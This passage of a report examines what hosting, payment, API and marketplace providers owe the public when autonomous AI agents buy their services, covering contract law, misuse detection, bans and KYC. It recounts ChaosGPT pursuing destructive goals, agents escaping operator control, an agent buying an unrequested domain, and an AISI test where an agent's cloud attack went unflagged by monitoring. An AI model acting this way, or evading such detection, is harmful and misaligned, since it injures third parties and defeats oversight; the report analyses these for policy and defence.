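# What service providers owe the public when their paying customers are autonomous AI agents

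## How an autonomous agent becomes a paying customer

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task of many steps without a person approving each one. Some steps cost money. An agent that builds a website needs a server and a domain name, and an agent that studies a market may have to pay for data. An agent's operator is the person or company that starts it and on whose behalf it acts. A provider is a business that sells to the agent. Most of these purchases are harmless. When an agent buys for a harmful purpose, and the provider knows this or could have worked it out, it matters whether the provider owes it to people outside the sale to find out who the customer is, refuse the order, or alert someone. Legislatures and courts wrote most of the rules on this with human customers in mind.

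Agents buy from four kinds of provider. Hosting services rent out servers and storage, and many also register domain names. Payment processors move the money, along with their partner banks and card issuers. API vendors sell access to software through an interface that other programs can call. Their most important product here is the language model, because most agents run on a model that someone else hosts and bills for. Marketplaces connect buyers with sellers of goods and human labour, so an agent can hire someone to pack a parcel or deliver a form.

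A customer of any of these businesses normally needs an account, a way to pay and proof that it may use what it bought. Cloudflare (2026), a large hosting and network company, lists the same needs for agents that write and publish software. Their proof is an API token, a secret string that a program sends with each request. Until recently, a person had to set all of this up by hand, through a sign-up page and a card form. Agents now get it in several ways, which differ a good deal in how much the provider learns about who is behind the purchase.

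### Buying on the operator's own account

On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe introduced a protocol that lets an agent open a hosting account, start a subscription, register a domain and publish a site. The operator signs in to Stripe, starts a project and tells the agent what to build. In a step Cloudflare calls discovery, the agent then runs a command that returns a machine-readable catalogue of services and picks the ones the task needs.

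In the next step, authorization, Stripe confirms the signed-in user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, the user grants the agent access through a consent screen. If it doesn't, Cloudflare immediately creates an account and sends back credentials, which Stripe's software stores for the agent to use. For payment, Stripe gives Cloudflare a token it can bill, so the agent never handles a card number. Stripe also limits the agent's spending with each provider to $100 a month by default, and the operator can raise that limit.

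InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that still need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting Cloudflare's terms of service, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code. When InfoQ published the article, Amazon, Microsoft and Google still required a person, not an agent, to open a cloud account.

The provider knows most about its customer in this arrangement, but its knowledge is still limited. Stripe's assurance is only as reliable as its own checks, and a user can start with a Stripe account that has no payment method attached yet. Under the protocol, any platform with signed-in users can also take Stripe's place, and Cloudflare's announcement sets no minimum check that the platform must make before vouching for someone. A coding tool that registers people by email address could therefore be vouching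 for little more than the address.

The spending cap protects the operator but does much less for anyone else. It applies to each provider separately, and InfoQ reports several dozen providers in Stripe's catalogue, so an agent that reached the default $100 cap at 24 of them would spend $2,400 in a month. Harmful purchases can also be very cheap. A domain name for a fake bank site often costs around ten dollars a year, and one Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ joked that registering domains by hand had been holding back a career in fraud. Another pointed out that in the companies' own demonstration video, the prompt asked for superseal.club and the agent took superseal.cc. An agent can therefore buy something its operator never asked for even when everyone involved is honest and the person is at the keyboard.

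### Spending from a delegated card or budget

An operator can also give the agent money to spend and leave the provider's sign-up process as it is. The agent gets a card, a sub-account or permission to draw on a balance, and can buy from any seller that accepts that form of payment.

SiliconANGLE reports that Coinbase, the US cryptocurrency exchange, lets a customer's agent work from an isolated portfolio or from the main account balance, and that customers decide how much the agent may do, from making a single recommendation to running a strategy on its own. According to The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto*, custom limits on spending, trade size and access to services were planned but not yet available at launch. An operator who wanted a firm limit at that point would have had to use the isolated portfolio and put in only what they could bear to lose. In September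 2026 the payments company Ant International launched a similar product for merchants, a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* reports that some of the largest US banks, including JPMorgan, restrict agents' access to personal accounts, while smaller banks allow it.

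When an agent spends from a delegated budget, usually no single business knows both who the customer is and what was bought. Anti-money-laundering law requires the bank or exchange to check who holds the account, but it usually sees only the seller's name and the amount. The seller knows exactly what it sold, but it may see an ordinary card payment with nothing to show that software placed the order, so it has little reason to ask about an operator. Several firms are building credentials that would let an agent identify itself and its operator, but most sellers do not yet ask for one.

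### Paying from a wallet with no account behind it

An agent can also do without an account altogether. The technical basis is x402, an open payment standard that Coinbase originated. Its name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web's basic protocol reserved decades ago and which hardly anyone used. An exchange runs like this:

1. The agent's software asks a server for something, such as a data file or an hour of computing.
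2. The server answers with code 402, a price, and the address to which the money should go.
3. The agent's software signs a transfer with the private key of its cryptocurrency wallet and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server, or a settlement service working for it, checks the payment, records it on a blockchain and delivers.

The currency is normally a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to hold its value at one dollar. None of these steps requires a name, an email address or a password. The payment replaces the account and access token used elsewhere.

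*Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes Conway, a project launched in February 2026 to sell computing services to autonomous agents. Its marketplace, Conway Cloud, offers Linux servers and access to language models for stablecoin, without requiring an account, identity check or human registration. Conway also includes the Automaton, an open-source agent template designed to buy what it needs from such a marketplace. The Automaton checks its task list and wallet balance at set intervals. It cuts spending when the balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero, so it has to earn money to keep running. Days after the launch, Christopher wrote that nobody had verified whether Conway could deliver at meaningful scale, so the design is better evidence of what people are trying to sell than of how much agents buy this way.

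Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, immediately objected that agents that lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI are a step in the wrong direction. The software developer Nader Dabit defended the project as the kind of odd experiment that has often advanced cryptocurrency. Christopher thought both had a point and wanted such agents tested in controlled settings.

The customer's identity is lost through the self-hosted wallet, a cryptocurrency account controlled by whoever holds its key, with no bank or exchange in between. x402 is not the cause, since Coinbase's own agent makes x402 payments from the account of a customer whom Coinbase has identified. Even a self-hosted wallet leaves some trace, because somebody launched the agent, somebody sent the wallet its first coins, and the blockchain publicly records every payment the wallet makes. But a program can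 create a new wallet instantly and for free, and a seller on Conway's model has nobody to contact when a complaint comes in.

An agent funded like this can also keep running after its operator has lost interest or lost the key, as long as it earns enough to pay for its server. An ownerless agent is one whose operator has abandoned it, has lost control of it, or can't be found. Contract law has particular trouble with ownerless agents.

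### Who the customer is in law

An agent cannot be the customer in the legal sense. It is software, and Stern and Greenwood point out in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that it can neither enter an agreement nor bear liability. When an agent buys something, the contract is normally between the provider and the operator, and the agent is the tool used to make it.

Two US statutes, both older than language models, support that result. One is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have enacted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer; New York has its own statute. UETA defines an electronic agent as, roughly, a program used to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Section 14, as enacted in Massachusetts (Massachusetts General Court,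 *Automated transactions; contracts*), provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or looked at the terms, and that an electronic agent and a person can form one too. According to the official comments, the intention to contract comes from the programming and use of the machine, so the machine itself doesn't need to intend anything.

The federal counterpart is E-SIGN, enacted in 2000 and codified in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. Subsection (h) bars anyone from denying effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute therefore requires that somebody answer for the agent, but other law determines who.

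This hardly matters in an ordinary sale, where the operator wanted a server, the agent rented one, and the operator pays for it. The hard cases are those in which the agent departs from its instructions. Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks for running shoes under $100 and whose agent buys a pair for £250. If a human employee did that, a court would ask whether the employer had actually authorised the purchase, or whether the seller reasonably believed it had because of something the employer said or did. The employer is responsible in either case. The second test is awkward to apply to software. *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a study by the law firm Cahill, asks what an operator has conveyed to a seller that received only a string of requests from a program. As of June 2026, Cahill knew of no court that had squarely applied either statute to a semi-autonomous AI agent.

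There are fairly good reasons to expect that courts will still hold the operator to the bargain. Courts have long attributed the output of automated systems to the businesses that run them; Cahill cites a 1972 federal appeals case involving the insurer State Farm. The operator chose the tool and could have set a limit on it, while the seller could not see the instructions. UETA's rule on mistakes doesn't help the operator much. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that agent gave no chance to correct it. The individual must also act promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This protects a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on an automated site. It doesn't seem to cover an operator whose own agent makes the mistake, which leaves the operator with only the terms of the contract and the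 general law of mistake to argue from. Cahill advises operators to assume that they will bear all the consequences of what the agent does, foreseen or not.

The drafters of UETA, however, treated an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, and said that courts might have to read the definition differently if programs came to act autonomously. Parties other than the operator also shape what an agent does. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, lists the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it and the developer who wrapped it in a product, all of whom give it instructions that the user may never see. It concludes that if anyone is an agent in the legal sense, with duties of loyalty and care, it is the company offering the service. Stern and Greenwood likewise think that such a company may be liable under the law of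 agency. That argument could give a disappointed operator someone to sue, though the company's terms of service will often disclaim responsibility. It would not obviously release the operator from the contract with the seller.

An operator's permission may also not be enough to make an agent a lawful customer. In March 2026 a federal court in California found that Amazon was likely to succeed in its claim against Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser had accessed users' password-protected Amazon accounts with their consent. The court reasoned that Amazon's letter telling Perplexity to stop had ended any authorization based only on the users' permission. When Cahill wrote in June, the order was on hold and an appeal was pending. If the reasoning survives, a provider that doesn't want agents as customers can legally bar them from its accounts by giving notice.

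The ownerless agent is an even harder case. Section 14 of UETA speaks of the electronic agents "of the parties", and E-SIGN requires that the agent's act be attributable to a person. If the operator has merely abandoned the agent, such a person probably exists, and the practical problem is finding them. If the agent has escaped its operator's control, or has copied itself to a server that no human decided to rent, it is unclear whether its acts can be attributed to anyone. The provider may not care at first, since it has been paid, but it has no one who is bound by its rules of use, who can be warned or sued, or who would mind losing an account. Cahill warns providers not to assume that an identifiable human can be held responsible for every agent.

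### Can an agent own the company that buys?

One proposed workaround is to give the agent a company, which is a legal person and can contract in its own name. On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, which builds financial tools for agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. JBizNews identifies it as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by a blockchain infrastructure vendor, claims that Manfred filled in the form for an employer identification number (EIN), a US business's tax number, then opened a federally insured bank account and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. It also claims that no human signed the founding documents.

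The tax step could not have happened quite as advertised without breaking the rules. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require every applicant other than a government body to name a responsible party who is a natural person, meaning the individual who ultimately owns or controls the entity. An online applicant also needs an existing taxpayer number. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* bars naming a stand-in who has little or no control over the entity's assets. As BlockEden.xyz itself points out, ClawBank's form either named a human who controls the company or was inaccurate. The speed of the result, which BlockEden.xyz puts at seconds, is not unusual, because anyone who applies online can get a number and use it immediately.

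It is less clear how the bank account was opened. US banks must identify the people behind a business customer, but neither BlockEden.xyz nor JBizNews names the bank or says whose identity it checked. BlockEden.xyz reports that the account was opened in the company's name. JBizNews reports that Manfred had announced having a bank account before the company was registered, in which case the account must at first have belonged to someone else. The personal blog post rentierdigital.xyz's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* states that ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, signed as the company's legal guarantor, though it gives no source for this. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* qualifies its report with "purportedly". Most likely, software filled in the forms and a person's identity made them valid. That is a real feat of automation, but the company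 would still have a person behind it.

Manfred probably wasn't the first such case. Three weeks earlier, on 8 April, the San Francisco startup Meow announced a platform on which an agent can form a company, get an EIN, open a business account and issue cards from one typed instruction, according to the Miami Herald. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* acknowledges that a human is involved. It says the process asks for a beneficial owner, verifies identity through the service Plaid, and takes about fifteen minutes.

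For a provider, such a company is a better customer than a bare wallet because it has a name, a tax number and an owner on file. But holding it responsible may achieve little. In Meow's design, the operator's parent company wholly owns the agent's company, can take its revenue at any time, and can shut it down by dissolving it, closing its account and cancelling its card. Limited liability ordinarily protects the operator's other assets, so someone harmed by the agent's purchases could identify the company but find that it has no money to compensate them.

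### What the provider knows about the aim

A provider may know who its customer is without knowing what the customer wants. A stated aim is a harmful goal declared in the agent's instructions, messages or public posts. The standard example is ChaosGPT, whose purpose was clear without any interpretation. In April 2023 an anonymous user took Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model plan and carry out a series of steps, and gave it a list of goals that began with destroying humanity. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, tried and failed to enlist a second AI model, and posted its intentions on Twitter, but did no known harm.

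An inferable aim is a harmful goal that a reasonable provider could work out from what the agent buys or does. Suppose an agent registers forty domain names, each a misspelling of the same bank's name, then rents a mail server and copies the bank's login page onto it. No message mentions fraud. Any one of these steps might have an innocent explanation (banks buy misspellings of their own names, for example), but together they leave very little doubt that the aim is fraud.

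Many of a provider's legal duties depend on its level of knowledge. A provider has *actual knowledge* when it is aware of the harmful aim, for instance because an employee has read the agent's instructions, but not when it merely could have discovered that aim.

A business has *constructive knowledge* of a fact when the law treats it as knowing that fact because it should have known. A registrar whose staff never looked at the forty names might have constructive knowledge of the fraud if a reasonable registrar would have looked.

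*Wilful blindness* lies between the two, where the provider suspects the truth and takes care not to confirm it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to actual knowledge, but only where the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning of it.

Agents are hard to fit into these categories because much of what they disclose goes to machines. Auto-GPT sent its goals to the model's vendor with each request, so the vendor's servers would have received the words "destroy humanity" repeatedly. A company that sold the same agent a domain name would have received only a name and a payment. It is far from settled that a vendor *knows* a sentence that passed through its computers but was read by no employee. If it doesn't, the provider best placed to see an agent's stated aim can avoid legal knowledge of it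 by letting only software read the requests. If it does, every API vendor has actual knowledge of everything its customers type, and could act on that knowledge only by screening all of it automatically.

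## How providers detect and act on breaches of their terms

Almost every provider publishes a list of forbidden uses and reserves the right to cut off customers who violate it. These terms already cover purchases made by agents, and a provider can enforce them without going to court. But the provider must first notice the harmful use, then be sure enough of what it found to cut off a paying customer.

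### What each kind of provider can see

The agent with forty misspelled bank domains, a mail server and a copied login page would look different to each business that supplied it. The API vendor that runs its language model would see the most, because each request contains the agent's instructions and a record of its work so far, and the model's reply contains the next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reconstructed real operations from such records. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how an espionage group, which the company links to Russia, used automated workflows to research and register domain names, configure the servers behind them, send phishing emails and watch for victims.

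A vendor can't see what happens to an agent's work once it leaves the model. Anthropic may see an influence campaign while its operators are still building it, but once the campaign is live, the company depends on public research and other firms' data. Operators can also split their work among providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI sometimes use different models at different stages. OpenAI might then see one part of a plan while a competitor sees the rest.

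A hosting company sees how much traffic its machines send, where the traffic goes, and what outsiders complain about, but it often knows little about what its customers run. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, promises in its customer agreement (2026) not to access customers' content except as necessary to provide or maintain the service or to comply with the law. Hospitals and law firms would be unlikely to store their files there without this promise, but it also covers criminals. One of the thieves in Anthropic's report used ten AWS machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The host would see heavy downloading and computing, which are normal uses of cloud machines.

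A payment processor sees amounts, dates and the two parties. Forty payments of about ten dollars to a domain registrar could come from a fraudster or a small web design agency. A marketplace knows which goods it sold and where they are going, but it can't see what the same buyer ordered elsewhere. So the providers that could stop the bank fraud most directly, by taking down the domains and the server, have the weakest evidence of what the domains and server are for.

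### What the contracts forbid, and who answers for the agent

The prohibitions are broad enough to cover almost any harmful agent. AWS's acceptable use policy (2021) has only six items, but they include all illegal or fraudulent activity, spam, and violating the security of any computer or network. The AI vendors' policies are more detailed. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits malware, phishing, websites and domains that mimic legitimate ones, and acquiring chemical, biological or explosive weapons or their precursors. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid fraud, illicit goods, breaking into other people's systems, and weapons "development, procurement, or use".

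Payment processors and marketplaces aim their rules mainly at sellers. ConductAtlas (2026), a company that tracks changes in other companies' terms, reports that Stripe applies the same provisions to a transaction whether a person or an agent starts it. These provisions include restricted categories of business, holds on funds with no maximum duration, and reserves of up to 100% of transaction volume. A reserve is money the processor withholds from a business's takings, usually to cover refunds and disputes. These powers could ruin an agent that runs a fake shop but have little effect on one that only buys.

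OpenAI also runs a kind of marketplace, since merchants can sell through its commerce features. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) list products that merchants may not offer there and let OpenAI remove products or sellers "for any reason". The list would not help if an agent ordered a legal product for a harmful purpose, and OpenAI would probably have to rely on its general usage policies.

Several providers now state that users are responsible for what their agents do. Anthropic's policy, in a version that ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, states that "users are responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" comply with it, including when the agent acts through a browser or another connected system. Its companion page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, gives examples of what an agent must not do, such as opening multiple accounts to evade detection or making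 unauthorised financial transactions. OpenAI's separate rules for its ChatGPT agent product forbid automated decisions in sensitive fields such as law enforcement without human involvement. The social network X changed its terms effective 9 October 2026, and its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) explains that users are responsible for their use of the service, including "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf".

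AWS's terms have the same effect without mentioning AI. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you". An operator therefore can't defend itself against AWS by arguing that the agent went beyond its instructions.

All these clauses depend on an operator who can be held to them. AWS asks for a valid email address and form of payment to open an account, but an operator who has disappeared won't answer emails or respond to payment disputes. AWS may also change its agreement by posting a new version on its website, and it treats continued use as acceptance, so an abandoned agent that kept its server running would accept new terms that no human had read.

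### How providers find a breach

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out the company's procedure. Anthropic learns of concerning activity from automated tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources. Investigators then review what the customer did and, where they can, identify the customer. Anthropic bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its detectors. It also sometimes shares information with governments and other companies, which raises separate questions about duties to report.

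The automated tools include classifiers, programs that score activity for signs of misuse. Scoring requests one at a time can miss dangerous customers, because their individual requests may be fairly ordinary. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had both helped find the accounts, 80% of which had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Technical skill and the number of attack techniques were both weak predictors of the rest of the score. One espionage campaign got the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software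 that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction. A detector that looks at single requests will tend to miss this kind of automation, so Anthropic is developing signals that cover whole sequences of actions.

Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so their sample provides little evidence about customers who revealed less, and none about those Anthropic never caught.

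Commercial monitoring can miss an AI agent's attack. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, on a copy of its own AWS research platform. AISI gave an agent an ordinary researcher's access and told it to reach data that researchers should not be able to read. One model put together a five-step attack that exposed other users' work and data, for under £150 in model usage. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected network traffic.

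This was one environment, and the alarms belonged to a cloud customer watching its own systems. A host looking for abuse among thousands of customers has a different job, though it would usually have less information than AISI's better system because it can't normally install sensors inside its customers' machines without their agreement.

Outsiders often report breaches that providers' own detection misses. OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Small hosts may depend almost entirely on complaints. Green Olive Tree, a managed hosting company in Virginia, states in its *Acceptable Use Policy* that it does not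 pre-screen what customers put on its servers.

A victim can usually complain only to the businesses it can identify. A bank that discovers a fake login page can look up the registrar and the host, but cannot tell from the page which company's model wrote it. The bank may also learn little from complaining. AWS, for example, tells people who report abuse when it has finished investigating, but does not share the details.

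### Warning, suspension and appeal

Anthropic reserves the right to warn a customer, or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access, even if it only suspects a breach. For businesses that use its API, it bases warnings on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. This makes sense for a company with thousands of users, a few of whom will always misbehave, but one harmful agent among them might stay below the threshold for some time.

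AWS may suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines, for example, that the customer's use poses a security risk to a third party or could be fraudulent. It can terminate the account at once if the problem cannot be fixed or the customer has not fixed it within 30 days of the suspension. Green Olive Tree decides in its "sole discretion" whether a customer has broken its rules and may suspend services "with or without notice". This is a considerable risk for a business whose website depends on that host, but a phishing victim would probably want every host to be able to act that fast.

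Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), more than sixteen times as many and about 63,000 a day. Software almost certainly makes most of those decisions. OpenAI (2025), which counted networks of accounts rather than individual accounts, reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted and described over 40 since February 2024.

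Anthropic's total of 11.4 million customers includes people who connected from countries the company does not serve, as well as those who breached its consumer and commercial terms. The company does not give a breakdown, and not all of these customers were necessarily dangerous. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. The public can't tell from the total or from these few dozen well-explained cases how many harmful customers go unnoticed.

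Both vendors let customers appeal. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans. If every wrongly banned customer had appealed and won, the error rate would be 0.4%. The true rate is probably higher, since some wrongly banned customers open an account with a competitor instead of appealing. We can't calculate it from these figures, because fraudsters with many fake accounts also have little reason to appeal, so the number of people who didn't appeal doesn't show how many bans were wrong.

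Somebody also has to make the appeal. Anthropic's form requires the customer to log in with the banned account. If an operator's agent loses its account, the operator can log in and explain what the agent was for. If an ownerless agent loses its account by mistake, there may be nobody to notice.

### Coming back under another name

The person or program behind a banned account can try to open another. Anthropic's policy forbids this, but the rule is hard to enforce against anyone who changes their email address, payment card and internet connection. The policy also forbids automated account creation, a rule that is awkward now that Cloudflare and Stripe offer account creation by agents as a product.

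According to Anthropic's September report, operators whom the company ties to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for Alibaba's own models. They disguised the accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. Another group automated the whole process of opening accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. Its bots filled in the sign-up forms, paid services solved the puzzles meant to keep bots out, and software got through the identity checks. The group then stored the verified accounts for later use.

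An attacker can also pose as a paying customer by stealing the API key that identifies that customer to the vendor. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Banning an account in such a case would cut off an innocent business, and the attacker would switch to another stolen key.

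An agent that pays from a self-hosted wallet can return even more easily after a suspension. A seller that requires no account can suspend only the server or service, and blocking the wallet's address achieves little because the agent can create a new wallet for free.

### Why most alarms would be false

Dangerous agents are presumably rare among agents that buy things, which makes them hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 agent accounts, of which 100 are harmful. It runs a test that catches 95% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then runs a second test on the flagged accounts, which is equally accurate and has errors independent of the first test's.

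| | All accounts | Flagged by the first test | Flagged by both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | about 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | | 0.9% | 47% |

More than 99 of every 100 customers flagged by the first test have done nothing wrong. Customers who break the terms are so rare that, even though the test flags a large percentage of them, they are far outnumbered by the small percentage of innocent customers it flags by mistake. At ten minutes per account, an employee would need about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks, to check the whole list.

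These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common harmful accounts are. If one account in ten were harmful, 91% of the accounts the same test flagged would be harmful. This is why a company can ban millions of fake accounts with few mistakes, if fake accounts are common where it looks, and still be unable to pick out the few agents planning serious harm.

In this calculation, adding the second test raises the share of correct flags from under 1% to 47%, but increases the number of harmful accounts missed from about five to about ten. The calculation assumes that harmless customers flagged by the first test are no more likely than other harmless customers to be flagged by the second. This is doubtful, because both tests would probably analyze the same conversation and be trained on similar examples of misuse. A company that probes its own network for weaknesses, for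 example, would set off both for the same reason. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the harmless customers flagged by the first, about 5,000 of them would remain on the list and fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

Evidence from a different source is more likely to be independent. A bank's complaint about a fake login page doesn't depend on the vendor's classifier, and neither does a host's record of where the phishing emails came from. In the Central African case, the outside investigators independently confirmed who was behind the accounts. A second language model that reads the same text as the first adds much less independent evidence.

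Very few agents have instructions to destroy humanity or empty other people's bank accounts. Those that do deserve a closer look than an account picked at random, because they are more likely to be a real threat. Suppose one in a hundred of them would really act on those instructions, rather than one in ten thousand. A flag from the first test alone would then be right about half the time.

Even this is too optimistic. The test's error rate would rise above 1% in such a group, because the harmless members write much the same things as the harmful ones. Some are novelists or people playing a game, and ChaosGPT itself may have been a stunt. Others are security testers such as AISI, whose agent had instructions to break through permission boundaries, reach other people's data and steal credentials. A model vendor that saw only these instructions would have had good reason to worry, but AISI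 owned the system under attack. If the test wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless accounts in this group, only about 3% of its flags would be right.

A vendor can't rely on a customer's claim to be a security tester, because an attacker can make the same claim and some people are both. According to Anthropic, one criminal claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Anthropic's policy allows security research with the system owner's authorisation, and professionals can apply for looser safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. If most genuine testers register with such a program in advance, an unregistered customer who gives an agent the same instructions is more likely to be an attacker.

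### What a contract can't do for the public

Even a provider that correctly identified every harmful agent would owe the public little under its own terms. In the United States and England, an outsider can normally sue to enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right, and a provider has good reason to avoid doing so. A pensioner who lost her savings to the fake bank site could therefore have no claim under the registrar's terms, even though they ban phishing.

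The wording also permits providers to act on breaches where the public might want them to be required to. AWS "may investigate" suspected violations and Anthropic "may" suspend, so neither breaks its own policy by doing nothing. AWS requires customers to defend it and cover its losses if a third party sues over how they used the service. This protects AWS but doesn't directly help the person harmed, and if the customer was an ownerless agent, AWS will probably have nobody to collect from.

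A provider may also waive its rules. OpenAI may grant partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its rules after considering the partner's identity, intended use and safeguards. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Such exceptions can be reasonable, since a public health laboratory or a military defence unit may need help that a vendor should refuse to strangers, but the victims of a bad exception have no say in it.

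A provider that suspends a customer loses that customer's fees, which can influence its decision. At the US internet company Cox, for example, staff noted what subscribers paid when deciding whether to cut off repeat copyright infringers. An agent won't demand refunds or write bad reviews, and it may spend more than a human customer if it works day and night.

Revenue gives providers only a limited reason to keep abusive customers, because providers also lose money to stolen cards and may lose other customers if their service becomes known for fraud. They have particularly strong reasons to act when they are harmed themselves. The accounts that Anthropic banned in the Alibaba case had generated millions of exchanges a day, but they were helping a competitor copy its product. It is less certain that a provider would ban an equally busy customer whose agent harmed only strangers. Providers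 do ban such customers, including the scammers and spies described in their own reports, but they choose which cases to publish.

### When the provider suspends the wrong customer

Google's account restrictions in 2026 complicate the case for faster suspension. In February, Google restricted users who had connected outside agent programs to Antigravity, its tool for writing software with AI agents. Google has since named OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Anthropic's Claude Code among the prohibited programs. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that on 27 February Google announced it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. It kept the ban on such tools and advised developers to use an API key instead. The rule seems to have had more to do with how people paid for and accessed Google's models than with danger to the public.

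Some users said they had not broken the rule. On Google's developer forum, vrbarros, in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, reported being suspended after a few hours of use and suspected a browser extension that only displayed the remaining quota. In *[URGENT] Antigravity AI Ultra ($250/mo) Account Locked*, a subscriber blamed an old, inactive documentation folder with "openclaw" in its name. Both explanations are guesses, since neither user could see how Google's detector worked. But a detector that searches for traces of a forbidden program could well make such mistakes, and the customer would have no way to check.

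Developers were therefore quick to blame Antigravity for another ban on 28 November, when a developer named Noah posted a notice that Google had disabled his entire account. According to the notice, the account appeared to belong to a group that violated Google's policies, possibly under the control of a bot, and Google might delete it from October 2027. Other developers wrote that they were now afraid to use Google's AI subscription, because a mistake could lose them their email, photos and files. Google restored the account the next day, called the ban a false positive, and said that Antigravity had nothing to do with it. Google's automated security system had flagged the account for abuse because Noah had left it unused for a while and then activated a trial subscription. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) followed the case as it developed.

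When an idle account suddenly starts buying things, a thief may have taken it over, or its owner may have just given it to an agent. Agents work at odd hours, act very fast and do many things at once, all of which fraud detectors have long treated as suspicious. As more honest customers buy through agents, these detectors will raise more false alarms unless providers adjust them.

Noah got the account back in about a day, after a post spread widely enough that Google's chief executive commented on it. A customer without that audience might wait much longer. Google responded by expanding text-message verification so that more people can unlock their accounts themselves. This requires a person with a phone who wants the account back, and an ownerless agent may have no such person.

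On 1 December Google also rewrote the Antigravity terms so that a violation affects only the user's access to Antigravity, not the rest of their Google account, and the user can appeal. This deters abuse less, since offenders keep their email address and everything attached to it. But it also makes mistakes much less harmful, which lets a provider act on weaker evidence. If 47% of flags are right, deleting a customer's account because of one flag would be reckless. Pausing the agent's purchases for a few hours and asking the operator to explain them is much easier to defend, provided the agent has an operator who reads the message.

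## Identity and monitoring duties of banks and payment processors

Most countries require banks, unlike hosting companies, to identify their customers and watch accounts for suspicious conduct, under rules known as know your customer, or KYC. These rules are the most developed legal means of finding the person behind a payment, so they are an obvious way to identify an agent's operator. But legislatures wrote them to stop money laundering and terrorist financing, and an agent's harmful purchase may involve neither.

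### What KYC requires of a bank

In the United States, know-your-customer (KYC) duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act, a group of statutes administered by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The duties are to identify the customer, find the beneficial owner, monitor transactions and report suspicious activity.

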